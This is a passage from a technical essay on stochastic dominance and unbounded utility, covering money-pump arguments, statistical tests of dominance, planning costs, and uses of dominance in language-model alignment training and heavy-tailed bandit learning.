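Gustafsson also objects that an agent has no reason to follow an old plan once it reaches a choice between unranked options. At offer 4, the ticket it declined is a sunk cost. This is a good objection to the claim that rationality *requires* the agent to stick to its plan. But dominance theory permits the agent to stick to it, which is enough to prevent the loss.

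#### Remembering what it declined

The agent could instead follow a simpler rule of never taking an option worse than one it previously declined. After giving up 100 for the ticket, it would refuse 99. In Gustafsson's pump, it would not choose the ticket minus 1 at offer 4 because it had already declined the ticket. The agent needn't foresee any offers, but it must remember the options it has declined, or at least those that no other declined option dominates.

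The rule makes an agent's choices depend on its past, which planning often doesn't. Suppose two agents have identical tickets, and someone offers each of them 99 for theirs. An agent that received its ticket as a gift may accept, but one that gave up 100 for it must refuse. After enough choices like this, an agent may act as though it ranked options that dominance theory leaves unranked.

The rule also needs an exception for new information. Suppose the agent gave up 100 for the ticket, learns that the ticket has won only 2, and can now keep the 2 or take 99 instead. Both are worse than the 100 it declined, so the rule forbids both, when it should let the agent take the 99. The rule also doesn't prevent the simple St Petersburg swap, because the agent sees the result before it has declined anything. Only planning rules out swapping every time.

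### A pump for agents that ignore small chances

Kosonen (2024) shows in *Probability discounting and money pumps* that an agent who ignores small probabilities can be exploited because they violate two axioms of expected utility theory, Independence and Continuity. *Independence* says that if A is better than B, then A mixed with a third prospect is better than B mixed with that prospect in the same proportions. *Continuity* rules out preferences that change abruptly at a probability of zero.

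The problem with Independence arises even in simple choices. Suppose an agent uses tail discounting and ignores the best 1% and worst 1% of each prospect. Someone is about to toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, the agent can choose between a guaranteed payoff of 5 and a 2% chance of 1,000. If it lands tails, the agent gets nothing.

1. After heads, the agent ignores half of the 2% chance. The other half makes the gamble worth about 10.2, so it prefers the gamble to the sure 5.
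2. Before the toss, planning to take the gamble gives only a 1% chance of 1,000 overall. The agent ignores this, so the plan is worth 0. Planning to take the sure 5 is worth 2.5.
3. An exploiter offers to guarantee, for a fee of 1, that the agent will take the 5 if the coin lands heads. The agent would then get 4 on heads and lose 1 on tails, which is worth 1.5.
4. The agent foresees that it will otherwise take the gamble, so it pays. But if it had refused and taken the 5 on heads, it would have been 1 better off however the coin landed.

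This agent can also protect itself by sticking to a plan, but after heads it must then turn down a gamble it values at twice the sure 5. Kosonen considers several ways to avoid the Independence pump, including sticking to plans, and still regards it as a difficult challenge for discounters. Agents that maximize bounded expected utility satisfy Independence, so they would plan to choose the same option they prefer after heads.

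### When nobody can offer the bets

No real seller can pay unlimited prizes. If a bank can pay at most 2⁴⁰ dollars, or about $1.1 trillion, a fresh St Petersburg game is worth $41 to an agent with linear utility. The agent will pay $1 to replace winnings of $32 or less but will keep $64 or more, so the pump doesn't work. Any chance that the bank has no limit makes the expected value infinite again, but someone would still have to sell the tickets, and McGee's argument would still need infinitely many bets. But anyone with a coin and an ordinary prize can exploit an agent that uses tail discounting.

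The risk of losing money is therefore a weak reason to give up unbounded utility. A stronger reason is that the agent knows it will later make a choice it already wants to prevent. Even this may reflect a problem with the test more than with the agent. *Satan, Saint Peter and Saint Petersburg* (Bartha, Barker and Hájek 2014) describes agents who can be money-pumped although their preferences have no obvious defect. The paper considers solutions such as binding one's later choices, and concludes that if these fail, money-pump arguments are invalid.

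*Unbounded utility functions and precommitment* compares the problem to Parfit's hitchhiker, a stranded traveller whom a driver will rescue only if the traveller will really pay after reaching town. The traveller wants to commit to paying, but once in town would rather keep the money. Many decision theories face such cases, so the need to commit isn't a decisive objection to unbounded utility. The post still concludes that bounded utility is safer and cleaner.

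Like Eve, an agent with linear utility has no best plan in the St Petersburg pump, so it is unclear what it should commit to. It prefers swapping only a prize of 2 to never swapping, and it prefers swapping 2 and 4 to swapping only 2. Each higher cut-off is better, but swapping every prize is worse than never swapping. If the agent chooses a cut-off of 1,024 and wins 2,048, it must keep the prize even though it would give up any finite sum for a fresh ticket. An agent with bounded utility also has a cut-off, but its utility function determines the cut-off.

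An agent could make such a commitment by rewriting its own utility function. Its current utility function gives it a reason to do so, which was not true of a mugger's promises. But Gustafsson argues that an agent that has to replace its preferences to escape a money pump concedes that they were defective. If the agent instead keeps its preferences and locks in its future choice, it is using an extra option that an exploiter could charge for.

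Dominance theory lets an agent keep both its ranking and its plan but, as with the mugger, whether it can be exploited depends largely on how it chooses among the permitted options. If it maximizes linear expected utility at each step, it will swap after every result, and the pump works again. If it maximizes the expectation of a bounded, strictly increasing utility function, it will swap only small prizes, as it would have planned from the start.

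## Can the rules be computed and learned?

An agent that compares whole plans can avoid dominated trades, but it first has to work out which plans dominate which. This is easy with two samples of the same size. The agent sorts each from worst to best and compares them rank by rank. One sample dominates the other if it is at least as good at every rank and better at some.

| | Worst | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | Best |
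|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sample A | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 8 |
| Sample B | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 7 |

Sample A dominates sample B. If A's best outcome were 6 instead of 8, neither would dominate, although A would still be ahead at the other four ranks. Sorting n outcomes takes roughly n log n steps, not much more work than averaging them.

Distributions described by formulas may have infinitely many levels to check, but the formulas often provide a shortcut. For example, one Pareto distribution dominates a different one exactly when its minimum is at least as high and its exponent is at least as low. With background noise, Tarsney's Upper Bound Theorem replaces the check at every level with a comparison of two ratios, though it misses some cases of dominance.

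### What a sample can show

Dominance between two samples doesn't guarantee dominance between the prospects they came from. Suppose prospect B always pays 0, and prospect A pays 1 except for a one-in-a-billion chance of losing a trillion. A does not dominate B, and its expected value is about −999. Yet there is a 99.9% chance that a million observations of A will all be 1, in which case A's sample dominates B's.

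An event with probability p has about a 95% chance of occurring within 3/p observations, so the agent would need about 3 billion observations to be fairly sure of seeing A's loss. For much rarer events, it has to rely on a model of the tail.

A small sample can be very informative if the model is correct. *Sequential Experimentation Under Generalized Ranking* (Cowan and Katehakis, 2015) estimates a Pareto exponent from the logarithms of the observations. With 100 observations, the typical error is about 10%, so an estimate of 1.05 is compatible with a true exponent of 0.95, which would make the mean infinite. With 10,000 observations, the error is about 1%, so the same estimate would show that the mean is finite, but only if the distribution stays Pareto beyond the largest observed value.

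Statistical tests of dominance take sampling error into account. Daniel McFadden's classic 1989 test starts from the hypothesis that X dominates Y and finds the level at which the data contradict it most. Such tests assume a sample size fixed in advance. Someone who checks after every observation and stops as soon as the result looks significant will reject true hypotheses too often.

In *Betting on Bets*, Arnold, Choe and colleagues (2026) solve this with a betting game. The tester picks a level z and stakes a fraction λ of their wealth on each pair of observations. They win the stake if X is at or below z and Y is above it, lose it if the reverse happens, and otherwise break even. If X dominates Y, the bet isn't favourable at any level, so the tester's wealth doesn't grow on average. By Ville's inequality, the chance that it will ever grow 20-fold is then at most 1 in 20. The tester can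 therefore check as often as they like and reject dominance if their wealth reaches 20 times the starting amount.

The best stake depends on how often each result occurs. If the tester wins 30% of the time and loses 10% of the time, wealth grows fastest when the tester stakes (0.3 − 0.1)/(0.3 + 0.1), or half, of it each round, and it typically reaches 20 after about 57 rounds. Since the tester doesn't know these rates or the best level, the method estimates them from past data and spreads the bets over many levels.

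In simulations where X and Y had the same distribution, three classical tests far exceeded their intended 5% error rate under continuous monitoring, while the betting test stayed within it. When Y had a real advantage, the betting test detected it after 116.7 observations on average, compared with 126.0 for the fastest classical test. Arnold and colleagues also applied the method to 849 pairs of baseball results, each comparing a batter's first and third turns against the pitcher Blake Snell in the same game. The test needed only a ranking of results from an out to a home run, so no one had to decide how many singles a home run is worth. After about 500 pairs, the tester's wealth passed 100, which is strong evidence that the third turn offered batters some advantage.

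Rejecting the hypothesis that X dominates Y doesn't establish that Y dominates X. That is much harder to show, because the probabilities that X and Y exceed a given level usually become almost equal far out in the tails. Arnold and colleagues show that no single test can gather evidence for every possible case of dominance. A test can confirm dominance only over a limited range of levels where the two probabilities differ by some minimum amount, or when the possible outcomes are few and known.

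When outcomes are unbounded, data alone can show that one option does *not* dominate another, but not that it does. An agent that assumed nothing about tails would therefore have no grounds for ruling out any option. Higher-order dominance also requires assumptions, because its version of the betting test requires a finite lower limit on outcomes.

### Planning when many options survive

An agent usually plans backwards, deciding what it would do at its last possible choices before moving to earlier ones. Dominance suits this method because three operations preserve it: adding a fixed amount to both prospects, mixing both with the same third prospect, and adding independent noise to both. If one way of continuing from some point dominates another, switching to the better continuation improves any plan that includes the dominated one. The agent can therefore discard the dominated continuation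 without knowing how it will reach that point or how much value it will already have.

The agent can also include background uncertainty in each comparison, which lets it discard more options. This is safe only if the background is independent of everything that happens in the plan.

The difficulty is the number of continuations that survive. Suppose a fair coin determines which of two choices the agent will face:

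- After heads, it can take a sure 1 or a fair toss between 0 and 3.
- After tails, it can take a sure 11 or a fair toss between 10 and 13.

The table gives each plan's chance of reaching four levels.

| After heads | After tails | At least 1 | At least 3 | At least 11 | At least 13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| sure | sure | 100% | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| sure | toss | 100% | 50% | 25% | 25% |
| toss | sure | 75% | 75% | 50% | 0% |
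| toss | toss | 75% | 75% | 25% | 25% |

Every plan beats each of the others at some level, so all four survive. If a random draw leads to one of 30 such choices, each with a separate range of payoffs, all 2³⁰ plans (more than a billion) survive. An agent that maximizes expected value needs only 30 comparisons.

A tie-breaking rule would let the agent keep one continuation at each choice, but some rules produce dominated plans. Suppose that after heads the agent takes a sure 1 instead of a toss between 0 and 3, and after tails it takes a toss between 0 and 2.9 instead of a sure 1.1. Each choice is permissible, but the resulting plan is dominated because the agent avoided risk after heads and accepted it after tails. The plan gives a 1/2 chance of 1 and a 1/4 chance of 2.9, while the opposite choices would give a 1/2 chance of 1.1 and a 1/4 chance of 3. The agent can avoid this by ranking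 its total payoffs with the same increasing utility function in every branch.

In *Distributional Multi-Objective Decision Making* (2023), Röpke, Hayes and colleagues measured how quickly the surviving sets grow. They generated five random planning problems of each size, all with two objectives, and had a program learn which policies (rules for choosing an action in each situation) no other policy dominated.

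| Problem size | States | Actions | Steps | Undominated policies (average) | Running time (average) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 5 | 2 | 3 | 13 | 1 min 21 s |
| Medium | 10 | 3 | 5 | 372 | 1 h 49 min |
| Large | 15 | 4 | 7 | 639 | 17 h 1 min |

Even on these tiny problems, the program rounded values to three decimals and merged similar distributions whenever a set grew too large during learning. Having two objectives does make the sets bigger, because it leaves more outcomes incomparable.

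Röpke and colleagues also tried a stricter filter that removes any policy dominated by a random mixture of the others. With a single objective, no one who maximizes the expectation of an increasing utility function would rank such a policy first. In the large problems, the filter kept 53% of the policies, so the agent would still have had hundreds to choose from.

### Planning with a bound or a cut-off

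Bounded utility always lets the agent choose, but the agent must apply it to the total outcome. In an example from Röpke and colleagues, a patient values a treatment by multiplying its effectiveness by its comfort. Treatment A is equally likely to be fully effective with no comfort or fully comfortable with no effect, and treatment B always scores 0.45 on both. A has higher averages, 0.5 on each, but the product is always 0 under A and 0.2025 under B.

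An agent with bounded utility also usually has to track the value it has already accumulated, because the starting total can change which option is better. The planner therefore needs a separate answer for each possible running total, and the number of totals can double with every random event. Rounding the totals keeps their number manageable, and under the ratio function an error of 1 in the total changes utility by at most 1/k. The exponential function needs no running total, but it is unbounded below.

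Truncation is harder to plan with. Whether a small chance counts at a late choice depends on how likely the agent was to reach that choice, as in Kosonen's money pump. Under tail discounting, it also depends on the outcomes in every other branch. The agent therefore can't discard a continuation until it knows the rest of the plan.

### Dominance in machine learning

Most machine-learning systems that use dominance turn it into a penalty or a constraint. Melnyk, Mroueh and colleagues (2024), in *Distributional Preference Alignment of LLMs via Optimal Transport*, use it to train language models on responses that people have approved or rejected. A response's score is the logarithm of the ratio of its probability under the model to its probability under a reference model. The method sorts the approved and rejected scores separately, matches them rank by rank, and penalizes the model at every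 rank where the approved response isn't ahead by some margin. This is the comparison of sorted samples again, with a smooth penalty instead of a yes-or-no answer. A 7-billion-parameter model they trained this way was among the best of its size on the AlpacaEval benchmark at the time.

In *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) apply stochastic dominance to the harmfulness of a language model's responses. An existing method, Safe RLHF, trains a model to be helpful while keeping the average harmfulness of its responses below a limit. Their alternative, RAD, compares the whole distribution of the model's harm scores with a reference model's, and can give extra weight to the most harmful responses. They trained versions of Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, and ran each method three times. One model scored the harmfulness of responses to test prompts, and another, GPT-4o-mini,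 compared pairs of responses to adversarial prompts from the HarmBench benchmark.

| Method | Safe responses | HarmBench: less harmful than Safe RLHF | HarmBench: more harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic fine-tuning | 55% | 11.5% | 68.1% |
| Safe RLHF | 93% | | |
| RAD, all quantiles equal | 92% | 38.0% | 39.8% |
| RAD, one quantile | 88% | 39.6% | 31.8% |
| RAD, only the highest quantiles | 97% | 28.6% | 24.9% |
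| RAD, exponential weights | 96% | 28.0% | 19.9% |

Putting more weight on the worst responses seems to help, though several differences from Safe RLHF are smaller than the variation between training runs. The scores in the first column also come from the same model that guided the training.

More importantly, RAD's constraint doesn't enforce dominance. It adds up the quantile gaps where the new model is less harmful than the reference and requires the total to be at least 10, but it leaves out the gaps where the new model is more harmful. Suppose the reference model's harm score is always 0, and the new model's is equally likely to be −40 or 10. The favourable gaps total 20 (a gap of 40 over half the quantiles), so the new model satisfies the constraint even though half of its responses are worse than anything the reference produces. Chittepu and colleagues acknowledge that their safety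 guarantee holds in full only when there are no unfavourable gaps. Melnyk and colleagues avoid this problem by penalising the violations themselves.

In reinforcement learning, where a program learns from rewards, *distributional* methods estimate the whole distribution of future reward and not just its mean. *Stochastically Dominant Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (Martin, Lyskawinski and colleagues, 2019) uses second-order dominance between these distributions to choose actions, which requires accurate estimates of their second moments. *Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) infers the rewards, and penalizes violations of first-order dominance while doing so. Its definition of dominance assumes that future reward has a finite mean, although first-order dominance doesn't require one.

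Another approach is to maximize an objective while requiring the result to dominate a benchmark. An investor might look for the portfolio with the highest mean return among those that dominate a market index. As *Learning to Optimize with Stochastic Dominance Constraints* (2022) recounts, linear programming can handle second-order constraints, but first-order constraints need integer variables, which are much harder to optimize. First-order constraints are harder because averaging two acceptable portfolios can produce an unacceptable one. Suppose the benchmark is a fair toss between 0 and 2, one asset pays 2 only on heads, and another pays 2 only on tails. Each asset matches the benchmark's distribution, but an equal split between them pays a sure 1, so it fails the first-order test because it can never pay 2. It passes the second-order test because any risk-averse investor would like it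 at least as much as the benchmark.

Newer methods handle the higher orders faster. *Higher-Order Stochastic Dominance Constraints in Optimization* (2025) replaces uncountably many constraints, one for each threshold, with a finite number, and solves the resulting problem by Newton's method. *Stochastic Dominance Constrained Optimization with S-shaped Utilities* (2025) builds the form of an approximate solution into a neural network, which then nearly converges in about 300 training steps instead of about 10,000.

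*Decision Making under Uncertainty when Preference Information is Incomplete* offers a compromise between dominance and a fully specified utility function. The method covers every utility function that fits some known facts about the decision maker, such as a few choices between lotteries, and optimizes for the worst case among them. This could supply the further rule that dominance theory needs without requiring the designer to pick an exact value for k.

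### Learning from heavy-tailed rewards

An agent that learns by trial and error also has to decide how long to keep looking for rare outcomes. In a *multi-armed bandit* problem, a learner repeatedly chooses among several options, called arms, whose reward distributions it doesn't know. Its *regret* is how much less it earns on average than if it had always chosen the arm with the highest mean reward.

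When rewards are heavy-tailed, one enormous reward can distort an ordinary average for a long time. *Bandits with heavy tail* (2012) therefore uses estimates that are less sensitive to extreme rewards, including a truncated mean, which treats any reward above a cut-off as zero. This cut-off, unlike those used in truncation as a decision rule, rises without limit as observations accumulate, so the estimate still approaches the true mean.

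The method needs slightly more than a finite mean. If the average of |X|^(1+ε) is at most u for some ε between 0 and 1, then according to *Improved Regret Bounds for Linear Bandits with Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2025), the truncated mean of n rewards is, with probability at least 1 − δ, within

4 × u^(1/(1+ε)) × (log(1/δ)/n)^(ε/(1+ε))

of the true mean. To halve this margin, the learner needs 4 times as many observations when ε is 1, 8 times as many when ε is 0.5, and 2,048 times as many when ε is 0.1. As ε approaches 0, the guarantee disappears.

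The learner must also know ε and u in advance to set the cut-off, as *Robust Mean Estimation for Optimization* (2025) points out. *Parameter-Free Heavy-Tailed Bandits* (2026) proves that a learner that doesn't know them has weaker regret guarantees. When ε is 1, for example, if such a learner's regret over T rounds is of order T^(2/3) in the worst case, it can't guarantee slower growth on individual problems either. A learner that knows u can keep its regret on each problem to the order of log T.

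*Visible Tails* (Do and Nguyen, 2026) identifies when a learner can do without this knowledge. Suppose one arm pays a sure 1 and another pays 2 million with a one-in-a-million chance and otherwise nothing. The second arm has the higher mean, but nearly all its results are zeros, so a sensible learner will probably stop trying it too early. The paper's condition excludes such cases. It requires that removing any sufficiently rare set of rewards, with total probability p, from the best arm lowers the mean by at most a fixed multiple of √(pv), where v measures the spread of the remaining rewards. The rewards the learner has seen then vary enough to indicate how much the unseen ones could add to the mean.

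Under this condition, their method achieves regret of order log T even if no arm has a finite moment above the first. The method can still be extremely slow, because halving the gap between two arms' means can roughly square the number of trials the learner needs. If the best arm violates the condition, any learner with a fixed budget for exploration can have regret that grows as a power of T.

All these results assume finite means, because otherwise regret is undefined. *Optimality of Thompson Sampling with Noninformative Priors for Pareto Bandits* (2023) requires Pareto exponents above 1 for this reason. A similar problem arises in *Adaptive Algorithms for Infinitely Many-Armed Bandits* (2025) when the arms' means themselves follow a Pareto distribution, because there is then no best arm to compare with. The paper instead measures success by how high the chosen arm ranks among all the arms.

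None of the machine-learning experiments with dominance tested an agent on infinite means. Röpke and colleagues used finite lists of outcomes, and the language-model studies used scores for finite sets of responses. A learner that averaged its rewards might not detect an infinite mean. After n plays of the St Petersburg game, the average prize is typically around log₂ n, or about 20 after a million plays. It would take around 2¹⁰⁰ plays for the game to look better than a sure 100.

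Cowan and Katehakis do cover infinite means, but they prove theorems instead of running experiments. They let the designer choose a score for ranking the arms, and they count how often the learner picks an arm that doesn't have the highest score. For Pareto arms with any exponent above 0, they give a method that keeps this count as low as possible in the long run. They suggest two scores that work when the mean is infinite: the median, and one over the exponent, which favours the heaviest tail.

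The median always ranks a dominating Pareto arm higher, but the exponent score does not depend on the minimum payoff. Suppose one arm has an exponent of 0.9 and a minimum of 1, and another has an exponent of 0.95 and a minimum of 1,000. Neither dominates. The exponent score ranks the first arm higher, although the second is more likely to reach any given level between 1 and 10⁵⁷.
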